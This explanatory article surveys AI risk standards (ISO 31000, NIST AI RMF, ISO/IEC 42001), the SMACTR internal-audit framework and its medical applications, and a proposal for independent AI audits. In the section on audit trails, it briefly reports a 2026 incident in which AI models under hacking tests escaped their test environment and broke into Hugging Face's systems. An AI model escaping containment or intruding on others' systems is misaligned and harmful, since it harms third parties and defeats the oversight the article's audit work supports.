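# Academic frameworks that combine risk standards, expert judgement and audits across the AI lifecycle

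## What the frameworks try to combine

Since 2020 researchers have proposed frameworks for checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system at every stage, from the decision to build it to its use on the market. The frameworks combine risk standards, expert judgement and audits, which organisations often keep separate. A risk standard is a published document on how to identify, rate and treat risks. Expert judgement is the assessment of questions that no test can settle by people with relevant knowledge, including domain specialists, engineers, users and the people a system affects. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in reported findings.

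*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one such framework on a tool that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. A simplified, imaginary example shows why one type of check may not be enough. Suppose a similar tool predicts from public records which applicants are most likely to become homeless, and the agency helps those with the highest scores first. Suppose also that families who sleep on relatives' sofas seldom appear in those records, so the tool scores them too low.

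If the agency relied on a risk standard alone, it would make someone responsible for the tool, decide how much risk to accept, keep a list of what could go wrong and review the list regularly. It could do all of this properly and still overlook the families, because a general standard contains nothing about housing records and the list includes only the dangers that somebody thought of.

An experienced caseworker might notice the gap in an afternoon, but she could not tell from experience how many of several thousand applicants the tool misranks. A colleague might also disagree with her, and without agreed criteria the agency would have little basis for choosing between their judgements.

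Suppose the criterion is that the tool must be equally accurate for every ethnic group. An auditor could test this by comparing old scores with records of who later became homeless. The auditor finds similar accuracy across groups and reports a pass. The finding is correct, but the auditor's records omit the same families as the tool's, and nobody had written the criterion to cover them.

The checks work better when each one informs the next. The caseworker draws on their knowledge to add the families to the risk list, the agency decides how large an error it will tolerate, and the auditor collects fresh data and measures the error. The frameworks try to organise this exchange and repeat it as the system changes.

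### The stages of the AI lifecycle

Timing affects what a check can achieve. The housing agency could repair the gap fairly cheaply while it was still choosing its data. After release it would have to rebuild the tool and perhaps reopen past decisions. The usual name for the whole sequence is the AI lifecycle, which has seven main stages:

1. Decision to build: what the system is for, who will use it, and whether AI suits the task at all.
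2. Data: collecting, cleaning and labelling the material from which the system learns.
3. Development: choosing a type of model, training it and building the software around it.
4. Testing: checking the system before anyone depends on it.
5. Release: putting the system on sale or into use.
6. Monitoring: watching how it performs in use and acting on what turns up.
7. Retirement: withdrawing the system safely.

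Frameworks divide the AI lifecycle into different stages. *Advancing accountability in AI*, a summary by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of its own work, puts planning and design together at the start and combines model building and validation in a later stage. Kim and colleagues begin with the "value proposition" (the case for having the system) and end with monitoring. The stages also overlap in practice, since a team that finds a fault in testing may have to go back to the data.

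### What a risk standard contains

Risk standards for AI are numerous and fragmented, but three documents show their range. ISO 31000 is the most general. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) intended it for organisations of any size and in any sector, so nothing in it is specific to AI.

ISO 31000 centres on a cycle. An organisation first sets the scope of the exercise, its context and the criteria for judging risks. It then assesses the risks by identifying, analysing and evaluating them. For the housing tool, the agency might identify the risk that families without records receive scores that are too low. It would analyse this risk by estimating how often it happens and how much harm it does, then evaluate it by comparing the estimate with the criteria set at the start. Engineers have more specialised methods for assessing risks, such as failure modes and effects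 analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways a design could fail and ranks them by importance.

Treatment comes next. The agency might decide that a caseworker must review every low score, then plan how to put this into practice. Throughout the cycle, ISO also expects the organisation to consult the people concerned, monitor and review the results, and keep records. These records are among the first things an auditor will want to see.

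ISO 31000 is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it, but they can use it to guide internal or external audit programmes. The 2018 edition remains current. ISO confirmed it in 2023 and has since marked it for revision, and its committee has drafted a third edition. The comment period on that draft closed on 1 March 2026, according to ISO's stage record.

The AI Risk Management Framework deals with AI alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published version 1.0 in 2023 for voluntary use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work under four functions:

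- Govern covers policies, roles, training and accountability. It includes keeping an inventory of AI systems and having a procedure for retiring them, and it runs through the other three functions.
- Map covers the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could help or harm. By the end, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- Measure covers the choice of metrics and tests, starting with the most significant risks. The organisation also records any risks that it cannot or will not measure.
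- Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a short guide to the framework, describes this as prioritising risks, responding to them and recovering from them.

Most users would begin with the govern and map functions, but NIST allows any order once a governance structure is in place. It expects organisations to return to each function as circumstances change.

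Testing therefore extends beyond the fourth stage of the lifecycle. In NIST's *Audience* (2023), test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) tasks take place throughout the lifecycle. Regular testing lets a team make corrections during a project as well as deal with problems afterwards. NIST also recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. Tests should take place under conditions similar to real use and continue once the system is running. The housing tool might perform well on last year's applicants and then get worse after a sharp rise in rents, which a single test before release would not detect.

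NIST's framework also uses expert judgement, but flexibly. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both. Organisations consult domain experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Each organisation sets its own tolerance, so two housing agencies could apply the framework with equal care and accept very different error rates. An auditor could check whether each agency had kept within its own limit, but the framework gives no figure for judging whether that limit was reasonable. NIST states that the listed actions are not a checklist, so anyone who wants to audit against them has to add more exact criteria.

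On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework for public comment, under the new name SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to use for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. NIST's diagram for the draft shows the same four functions as version 1.0.

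ISO 31000 and the NIST framework have much in common. The OECD drew on both, and on its own guidance for responsible business, to set out four steps: define the scope and criteria, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the process. The OECD's assessment step covers society as well as individuals, because small risks can add up to a larger one.

The third document, ISO/IEC 42001, differs from the other two in that an organisation can earn a certificate for meeting it. ISO publishes it jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). The requirements apply to organisations that use AI as well as to those that supply it.

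Certification needs competent certifiers, so ISO/IEC (2025) issued a companion standard for them, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. ISO/IEC treat certification as third-party work, done by an outside body. The 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European standard, and the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), published its national edition in May 2026. A certificate applies to the organisation's management system, so the housing agency could hold one and still run a tool that misjudges some families, although it should then have a routine for discovering the mistake.

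All three documents are voluntary in themselves. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used.

### Audit and assurance

Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, defines auditing in the broadest sense as an independent examination of any entity in order to express an opinion on it. For AI, he adds that the process is structured and that the auditor compares past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms.

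People nevertheless use the word "audit" for different activities, partly because AI researchers took it from several fields. Financial auditors verify a company's accounts. Safety auditors check whether a business does what its own policies and the law require. Social scientists use "audit study" for a type of field experiment. In one that Mökander describes, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. An outsider who feeds test photographs to a face-analysis system and compares the error rates is following this last tradition, and may never speak to the company that built the system. Mökander warns that without a shared meaning, claims that an AI system has been audited are difficult to verify.

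Audits differ partly in who does them. In an internal audit, employees of the organisation that builds or uses the system examine it, but they can't be on the team that built it. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone acting for the customer does the work, as when the housing agency inspects the company that sold it the tool. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the developer and its customers. Kim and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which might include an audit department in the same company.

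The more independent auditors are, the less access they tend to have. Access covers the system's outputs, internal workings and data, as well as documents, staff and computing power. Internal auditors can usually get more access, but they have an employer to please. External auditors have less reason to be lenient but may never see the critical data. Mökander points out that safety auditors already face this problem, because they depend on the cooperation of the businesses they examine and often struggle to obtain evidence. He expects intellectual property rights and privacy law to restrict AI auditors in a similar way. Safety audits have also sometimes turned into box-ticking, which can create a false sense of security.

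Audits also differ in whether they examine process, meaning how people designed, built and governed a system, or outcome, meaning how the system behaves and what effects it has. Mökander distinguishes process-oriented audits, which look at a company's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which look at the system's properties and capabilities. He finds plenty of research on each but little contact between the two bodies of research, and argues that a workable audit needs both. Safety engineering offers a reason to look beyond the technology, since most accidents with engineered systems arise from flawed requirements or the way people handle the system rather than from broken components.

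The link between a good process and a good outcome is less certain. Kim and colleagues interview staff to assess the process and examine data, models and experimental results to assess the outcome, but they do not try to show that a good process causes a good outcome. They treat the link as widely accepted and say that proving it would require long studies across several fields. Until someone does those studies, orderly procedures are a poor substitute for testing the system itself.

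Assurance is the wider activity of giving people justified confidence in a system. It covers how the system was developed as well as what it does, and it can include an audit. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply than most. They describe an audit as concentrating on outcomes, usually happening after release and looking for failures to comply, whereas assurance also examines the process, continues through the lifecycle and helps the team to improve. Mökander counts the examination of processes as auditing, and he notes that the large accountancy firms offer AI auditing "(or 'assurance')" as a service. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have used "audit" for much of what they mean by assurance.

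### Five questions for comparing frameworks

Since the labels are unreliable, a reader can learn more about a framework by asking what its users actually do:

1. Which standard do they measure the system against? It may be a published risk standard, a law, or a set of criteria written for the occasion.
2. Whose judgement do they use, and can those people change the result or only comment on it?
3. Who carries out the audit, and with what access?
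4. Which stages of the lifecycle do they cover?
5. What evidence shows that the framework works? Kim and colleagues distinguish usability, meaning that the intended users find a method easy to apply, from effectiveness, meaning that using it causes the desired result, such as the discovery of a fault. In their view most existing approaches lack empirical evidence of both.

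## SMACTR: an internal audit from first proposal to launch

Outside researchers usually audit an AI system after its release, when it may already have harmed people. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies audit their own systems earlier, while engineers are still building them and managers can still cancel the project. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google.

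SMACTR is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is a document or record used as audit evidence, such as a test result or a risk register. A dedicated team of employees carries out the audit with help from the product team, and the artifacts from all five stages make up the audit report.

The auditors measure the system against the company's own AI principles. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives that had issued such principles. They acknowledge the criticism that many of these principles are vague, but use them because no formal, universal standard existed. They treat each failure to meet a principle as a risk, which engineers can then analyse like any other. An engineer would struggle to test for "privacy", for example, but could easily check whether a product stores photographs of people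 without their consent.

### Practices from aerospace, medicine and finance

Commercial aviation has about one accident for every two million flights. Raji and colleagues credit decades of joint work by manufacturers, airlines and regulators, and they take three tools from the industry:

- Checklists help designers to remember unusual cases and known failures. People can tick boxes without thinking, so the questions should be open ones. An engineer should have to describe how she assessed an ethical risk, since "yes" is too easy an answer to whether she did.
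- Traceability means being able to link each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. This is difficult in AI, because large datasets often have unclear origins and nobody can easily say what a model's internal numbers mean.
- FMEA, the ranking of possible failures, starts with known problems, which the team collects from earlier research, technical documents and the experience of designers, engineers and managers. Engineers in many industries use it, but Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to apply it to ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

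SMACTR draws on the design controls that US law requires for medical devices. These are documented procedures for making sure that a finished device suits its intended use and that its makers have anticipated the risks. How strict the controls are depends on the intended use, which puts a tongue depressor in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. Likewise, an algorithm that is harmless for finding cats in photographs could be dangerous for finding tumours in scans. Manufacturers keep the evidence in a design history file, which includes a hazard analysis that they must update as they discover new risks.

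The model for access comes from finance, where internal auditors can typically see any information and records they need and speak to anyone in the organisation. But when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer" instead of examining it. In the 1970s, a corporate scandal and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to inspect the systems directly.

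These practices do not transfer easily to AI. Aerospace and medical device companies write detailed requirements and keep records as they go. AI teams tend to work in short cycles and change direction often, so the records an auditor needs may not exist. Raji and colleagues accept that an audit will be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they think AI development would benefit from slowing down.

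### Scoping

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, that builds AI for other organisations. Its five principles are transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (avoiding harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. Another wants a tool for screening possible cases of child abuse, similar to tools that real agencies have used.

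In the scoping stage, the product team provides a document setting out what the product must do and a statement of the principles it must respect. The auditors study the product's purpose and similar products elsewhere, with little examination of the system itself, then write two documents. A social impact assessment describes how the system might affect people's health, rights, communities and ways of life, and how severe the harm could be where the system is used. An ethical review covers who is likely to be affected and whether the project fits the company's principles.

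Raji and colleagues call it essential to include outside experts and marginalised groups in the ethical review at this stage, because developers build their own assumptions into a system and may not notice them. A diverse ethics board should also examine the proposal and record its views. For the child abuse tool, the reviewers might include social workers and parents who have been through an investigation. However, Raji and colleagues do not say that the board can stop a project. They also give outsiders no specific role in the four later stages, so a parent who raised a concern during scoping would have to rely on the auditors to follow it up.

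The possible harms of the two projects already look very different. A faulty photo booth would annoy some customers and exclude others, while a faulty screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

### Mapping

Next, the auditors map the people involved, compile a list of contacts, and write an overview of the development process and the technical system. They also review existing records and interview engineers and other staff. Interviews matter because a series of sensible decisions can result in a bad product. For example, one engineer may choose a dataset and another a type of model, each for good reasons, without either seeing how the two will work together.

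Interviews can also reveal ethical choices that the engineers have not recognised as such. If the screening tool flags too many families, it will overwhelm staff and may lead to needless separations, but if it flags too few, children will stay in danger. Reducing one type of error usually increases the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse, and the auditors should record that decision and the values behind it.

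The team begins the FMEA during mapping. For the photo booth, one likely failure is that the detector won't work for people whose expressions differ from those it was built to recognize. These might include some autistic customers and people from cultures where people usually keep a straight face in formal photographs.

### Artifact collection, model cards and datasheets

The auditors now write a checklist of the documents that the development process should have produced, and the product team hands over those documents. If any are missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write them retrospectively, or the auditors can write them themselves. A document written afterwards is better than none, but it is weaker evidence of what people knew at the time.

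Model cards and datasheets are especially useful as evidence. A model card describes how engineers built a model, what they assumed, what the model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet records how people collected a dataset, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting it and what the data are suitable for. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, two of the nine authors, had earlier helped devise these documents.

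The photo booth's model card includes a warning that somebody might mistake a smile for happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 face images with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Women make up 58.1% of the faces, and people aged 45 or under make up 77.8%.

The skin-tone figures in the example are reversed. Raji and colleagues describe 85.8% of the faces as darker-skinned and 14.2% as lighter-skinned, but their source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), reports 85.8% lighter and 14.2% darker. In a real audit, a team that trusted the reversed figures might add more photographs of the group that already dominates the collection. Auditors therefore need to check important figures in a datasheet against the original data or the source.

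Later researchers have found other weaknesses in this kind of evidence. *SMART*, a proposal on documentation for clinical AI, points out that existing model cards and datasheets do not consistently include a controlled history of changes. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell who altered a card or when. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) rates SMACTR as relatively mature on auditing but notes that it relies mainly on documents for evidence.

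### Testing

Auditors do most of their own testing in the fourth stage, starting with the risks the FMEA ranks highest. Raji and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make the system fail. For the photo booth, the auditors could try pictures chosen to confuse the smile detector. For the screening tool, they could enter a range of family profiles, varying details that correlate with race or income, to see whether the tool has learned a bias.

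The auditors use the test results to update the FMEA and fill in an "ethical risk analysis chart". They estimate the likelihood of each failure from how often it occurred in the tests, and its severity from the earlier work, particularly the social impact assessment and the interviews. They then combine the two into a rating of high, mid or low.

The table below illustrates the method for the photo booth, with failures from an FMEA beside ratings from a risk chart. Some of the failures come from Raji and colleagues' example, but the ratings are invented.

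| Possible failure | Cause | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera ignores people who smile in unusual ways | Training photos show a narrow range of smiles | Some customers cannot use the booth properly | High | Mid | High |
| Camera misses more smiles from older or darker-skinned people | CelebA has fewer of their faces | Some groups get worse service | Mid | Mid | Mid |
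| Booth stores faces without consent | Designers left out a consent screen | Customers lose privacy | Low | High | Mid |
| Camera takes a picture when nobody is smiling | Detector confuses other expressions with smiles | Customer gets a bad photo | Mid | Low | Low |
| Client uses smiles to measure customers' happiness | Client misunderstands the output | Client draws wrong conclusions | Low | Mid | Low |

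Raji and colleagues give no formula for combining likelihood and severity, so two careful teams could produce different rankings. They also leave out how hard a failure is to detect, a third factor that many engineers use. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes an FMEA that scores all three factors and multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number". A hardware failure scores only 5, partly because staff would almost certainly notice it. A wrong prediction from an unreliable model scores 240, which includes a factor of 10 for difficulty of detection.

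How easily the company can detect a failure could also change the photo booth's ranking. A customer who gets a bad photograph can see the problem and complain, but someone whose smile never triggers the camera may walk away, and the company may never find out.

### Reflection and the two endings

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles they confirmed during scoping and finish the risk analysis. They should consider how people will actually use the system, which may differ from what its designers intend. The auditors and engineers then write a plan for reducing the risks.

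The records go into an algorithmic design history file, which Raji and colleagues adapted from the medical device industry. It should contain or point to everything needed to show that the team followed the company's principles and that the benefits outweigh the known risks. Someone who was not involved should be able to reconstruct the main decisions from it. The audit team bases its summary report on this file.

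Company X can approve the photo booth once it makes some changes. It could train a new version of the detector on more varied faces, and treat a smile as a pose for a photograph rather than a sign of emotion. The smile trigger could be off by default, with the booth asking permission before using it. A notice could explain how the company stores and protects pictures of customers' faces.

Company X might pause or cancel the child abuse tool while it considers whether anyone should use AI for this purpose and whether its own team could reduce the risks enough. Raji and colleagues leave the matter open. They made up both cases, so the two endings illustrate how the process is meant to work but cannot show that it would lead to good decisions in a real company.

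### Access against independence

The argument for internal audit depends largely on access, which outside auditors often lack. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) studied the social media platform from outside with only part of its code, and it lists the dead ends it reached. The paper regards this list as what SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection stages would produce if the auditor could not reach the engineers or see undisclosed settings.

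Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) adapted SMACTR for health care in *The medical algorithmic audit*. They argue that auditors can get most of the benefit by testing a model on new cases, without seeing its code. They also give low priority to access to the complete training data, because a model's errors on those data often have little to do with its errors in use. Auditors still need datasheets, earlier test results and access to people who know the system, all of which insiders can get more easily.

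Internal auditors can also start sooner. An auditor who joins during scoping can question whether a product should exist. Outside auditors could start as early only if the company invited them.

The main objection is that internal auditors work for the company whose product they are judging. Raji and colleagues admit that this makes independence difficult and that audits could become "acts of reputation management". They advise auditors to be aware of their own biases and the company's, and to follow a fixed procedure. To support the procedure, they cite surveys on tax audits, which found that an established method makes companies more willing to accept the results. This is useful evidence about persuading the people under audit, but it is little help in predicting whether an employee will report something that could delay a profitable launch.

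The company also writes the principles, chooses which products to examine and decides what to do about the findings. If its principles are weak, an honest auditor could complete all five stages and approve a harmful product. Companies can give auditors some protection by having them report to the board as well as to management, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes, but the auditors would still be employees.

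Raji and colleagues point to the good record of internal audit in finance, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, but recognise that in those industries it is only one part of a wider system of checks. The comparison therefore supports using internal audit alongside outside scrutiny more than it supports trusting internal audit alone. SMACTR's documents could help outside auditors, but the framework does not specify which documents a company must share.

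### An audit of a hip fracture detector

The most detailed test of SMACTR on a real system comes from medicine. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues applied a modified version to a model that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. They had trained the model on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, and no hospital was yet using it to treat patients.

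The model did very well in ordinary tests. The researchers compared it with five radiologists on 400 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The model scored 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969 on a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

For the audit, the researchers defined the model's purpose, carried out an FMEA and checked its accuracy for different types of patient and fracture. These planned checks revealed no obvious problem. A radiologist then looked at each of the model's errors and noticed that patients with abnormal bones or joints kept appearing. The team found six such cases among the 400 X-rays. The model had got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of the whole set.

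Three mistakes in six cases can't establish a reliable error rate, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The purpose was to find possible dangers to investigate properly. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring these cases and, if the weakness is confirmed, telling hospitals not to use the model on patients with deformed hips. The radiologist also found that the model had missed a badly displaced fracture, which a human would probably spot easily.

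The result supports one of the main ideas behind SMACTR, since finding the weakness took both a specialist's judgement and a measurement. It reveals less about internal audit as an arrangement, because Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who conducted the audit, had helped to develop the model and so was not independent even of the team that built it. The researchers also lacked data on race and ethnicity, so they could not check whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

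They found another serious problem without the audit, by testing the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in the United States. Its overall score was still 0.980, but at the cut-off they had chosen for identifying a fracture, it detected only 75% of fractures, down from 95.5% in Adelaide. They judged that the model would be unusable at Stanford unless someone adjusted the cut-off. An internal audit that used only the developer's own data could easily miss a fault like this.

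Audits that don't use SMACTR can also find groups for whom a model performs poorly. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes one such audit, of two models for identifying patients who might benefit from a conversation about their future care. The auditors asked clinicians to assess patients and compared their answers with the models' predictions. One model tended to miss more of the relevant patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". The hip fracture audit shows that SMACTR can help people find faults, but without a direct comparison it is hard to say whether the full process finds more than a simpler audit would.

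### Selection, thresholds and monitoring

Raji and colleagues leave others to choose which systems to audit. Their process is for organisations that have already decided to hold an audit, and they suggest a lighter version for cases that need less scrutiny. They note that each industry decides in its own way what deserves a full audit. Without an outside rule, a company could audit its photo booths thoroughly and never audit its screening tools.

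They also leave open what counts as good enough. If a system works better for one group than another, engineers will want to know how small the gap has to be. Safety engineers usually set a limit below which they consider a risk tolerable, and Raji and colleagues hope that people will develop similar limits for ethical risks. Until then, engineers who retrain the smile detector will have no agreed way to tell whether it passes.

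Liu and colleagues partly answer this with "hard stop" thresholds. Developers, clinicians and others agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, and the hospital immediately stops using the system if it falls below that level. They warn against using FMEA scores for this purpose, because the scores only rank risks against each other and do not measure safety. Setting a minimum in advance appears to be rare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found no study that had set one for different groups of patients.

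SMACTR offers little guidance for after launch. Raji and colleagues recommend further adversarial testing of products already in use, and their process diagram ends with tracking whether the agreed changes happen. They don't specify who should do this work, how often, or what should trigger a new audit.

Liu and colleagues go further by planning for repeat audits and giving developers and hospitals separate tasks. A developer can retrain the model or change its cut-off. A hospital usually can't do either, but it can have a doctor check the results, limit which patients the system is used for, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues consider it unsettled who should carry out the audits, because few people have both the clinical and the technical skills, but they would prefer developers and users to do them together.

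Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022), in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, set out a plan to try this at University Hospitals Birmingham in England, which was already using an AI system called DERM to help sort patients with suspected skin cancer. They would take DERM through all five stages and interview the people involved about whether the process helped them detect and report safety problems. The paper is a protocol, so it contains no results.

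Hospitals may find regular audits difficult to sustain. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. Most of their AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. Where monitoring took place, staff most often compared the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand. A lack of time and money was among the biggest obstacles. Even specialist teams can be slow to start monitoring. *State of the AI* comes from a group that has developed AI for radiology since 2019 but began monitoring it in earnest only in spring 2024.

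## Independent audit on the model of accounting and aviation

An internal audit such as SMACTR takes place only if the company wants one. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposed that outside auditors examine AI systems. Companies are often reluctant to accept outside assurance, so the proposal relies on insurers, courts and government agencies to give them strong reasons to do so. The paper's 20 authors include computer scientists, a law professor, NASA researchers, an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re and a former chairman of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

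The proposal covers "highly automated systems", which analyse data, use an algorithm to make a decision and act on it automatically. Falco and colleagues have in mind uses such as self-driving cars, medical devices and financial trading, where a mistake could kill people or lose a great deal of money. Each industry would decide which of its systems need an audit. A housing tool that only advises a caseworker would probably fall outside the definition.

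Like Raji and colleagues, Falco and colleagues want something easier to test than general ethical principles. They propose three things that an auditor could check: a risk assessment before use, an audit trail during use, and adherence to the rules of each place where the system operates.

### Assessments before use

Before release, the developer lists how the system could endanger people and finds acceptable ways to reduce each danger. The list should cover everyone who might use the system or be affected by it. Falco and colleagues want companies to disclose the known risks and their responses to them, even when nobody can explain how the algorithm works.

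Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a well-understood feature is safe. They can't do this for a whole self-driving car because nobody can define every situation it might meet, so they also need stress tests. If a system keeps learning after release, they have to repeat the assessment as its assumptions go out of date.

For the method, Falco and colleagues point to three existing standards, which they describe as broadly ranking harms by probability and severity:

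- IEC 31010 is a guide to choosing and applying techniques for assessing risk. An organisation still has to pick the technique that suits its system.
- ISO 13849 covers the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe. The preprint misprints the number as 13489. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives it correctly.
- BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots. It lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, with advice on reducing each one and on checking that the measures work.

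ISO 13849 has the most definite procedure. As SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* explains, an engineer considers how serious an injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. The last two answers help indicate how probable the harm is. The three answers determine the "performance level" that the safety function must reach. In Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, the levels run from a (low risk, minimal measures) to e (high risk, comprehensive measures).

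Suppose a robot delivers medicines in a hospital. Its emergency brake must reach level e if a collision could kill a frail patient, the robot is among patients all day, and they can hardly get out of its way. A light, slow robot that could only cause a bruise and seldom meets anyone who couldn't step aside would need level a.

This kind of ranking suits physical injuries, because most people agree that a death is worse than a bruise. Deception or a loss of privacy is harder to grade, and a new system has no accident record to use for estimating probabilities. Falco and colleagues also suggest a "building code" of minimum specifications for highly automated systems, but acknowledge that nobody had written one yet.

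### Audit trails during use

Aircraft carry flight data recorders, or "black boxes", so that investigators can reconstruct what happened before an accident. Falco and colleagues want AI systems to have an equivalent that records what the system did and the circumstances at the time. The contents would depend on the industry. A medical device might record the time of every keypress along with readings from its sensors. Trading firms already record each trade, but they may also need to record how a machine contributed to the decision.

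The recorder supplies only part of the evidence. Falco and colleagues describe accident investigation as a human process in which investigators take witness statements, collect forensic evidence and interpret both alongside the recorded data. Suppose a drug pump's log shows that a nurse silenced an alarm shortly before a patient's overdose. The log would not show that the alarm had sounded falsely all night and that the staff had stopped believing it. Investigators who relied on the log alone might blame the nurse and leave the faulty alarm in place.

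When Falco and colleagues wrote, social robotics and similar fields had no standard specification for a recorder and no agreed process for investigating accidents. They argue that AI needs both, along with trusted investigating agencies, before people can have as much confidence in it as they have in aviation.

Falco and colleagues would also go further than aviation in sharing data. Airlines report incidents voluntarily, and the public sees only as much analysis of the combined data as an aviation safety group approves. Falco and colleagues want compulsory public disclosure of anonymised data on AI accidents, including near misses, so that independent researchers can study them. They accept that lessons from one type of system may not help with another.

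A 2026 dispute illustrates the importance of access to records. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the AI agents had done. OpenAI had not agreed, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The two companies had no contract, so Hugging Face had little leverage. Air crash investigators, by contrast, have legal powers to obtain the flight recorder without the airline's agreement.

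### Adherence and the sector boards

A single system may have to follow several sets of rules. Falco and colleagues give the example of a robot in an assisted-living home, which is subject to its city's privacy rules and to health-sector regulations. An auditor would check the robot against both.

Falco and colleagues propose a national oversight board in each industry to decide cases where an audit raises doubt about whether a company followed the rules. Local committees could add their own requirements. Nevada, for example, might supplement the work of a national board for vehicles. Guides for each industry would set out good practice, as Singapore's financial regulator has done for banks and other financial firms.

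This would create many new bodies, all needing money and staff. Falco and colleagues think this is worthwhile because they expect several small boards to adapt faster than one large regulator. They don't say who would appoint the boards' members or whether a company could appeal.

### Audit rules and their enforcers

The proposal bases its case for enforcement on financial accounting. An open process would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into rules that a company either complies with or does not. Companies would check their compliance as part of their yearly internal controls, and an outside auditor would confirm the results. The public would rely on the auditor's findings, so companies would not have to publish their trade secrets.

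Falco and colleagues date the equivalent step in accounting to 1973, when they say generally accepted accounting principles came into place and the US Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to adopt them in less than 18 months. American accounting rules are older than that, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that has kept them up to date ever since, began in 1973. Falco and colleagues add that people trust audited accounts except where there is fraud, as at the energy company Enron in 2001. This is a large exception, since fear of fraud is the reason many investors want an audit.

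Falco and colleagues then name three groups that could demand an AI audit.

Insurers need to know what could go wrong with a system, how likely it is and who would be responsible. Responsibility can be hard to establish. If a garage repairs a flat tyre on a self-driving car and disturbs its sensors, a later crash might be the fault of the garage, the manufacturer or the owner. Risk assessments and logs would help an insurer work out who was at fault. Most companies depend on insurance, so audits would spread quickly if insurers refused to cover unaudited systems.

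Courts could have a similar effect when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian whom its sensors failed to recognise. A court might rule that a driver should have been in the front seat, ready to take over. As the technology improved, courts might expect other precautions, which could come to include an independent audit.

Government agencies could require audits, and they can fine companies or shut them down. Falco and colleagues would rather start with incentives, such as tax relief, while regulators are still learning about the risks. New York City has since passed a law that requires audits of hiring algorithms.

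Falco and colleagues argue for the scheme by analogy and did not try it on a real system. They acknowledge that it would need testing and refinement.

### Yes-or-no answers to contested questions

ForHumanity, a US charity that writes audit criteria for AI, has done the most to develop the idea. Its executive director, Ryan Carrier, is one of the 20 authors, and Gregory Falco and Ben Shneiderman are ForHumanity fellows. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI systems* argues for binary criteria, which independent certifiers would check in regular, mandatory audits. With binary criteria, two auditors with the same evidence should reach the same answer, and a company can't negotiate a verdict of "mostly compliant".

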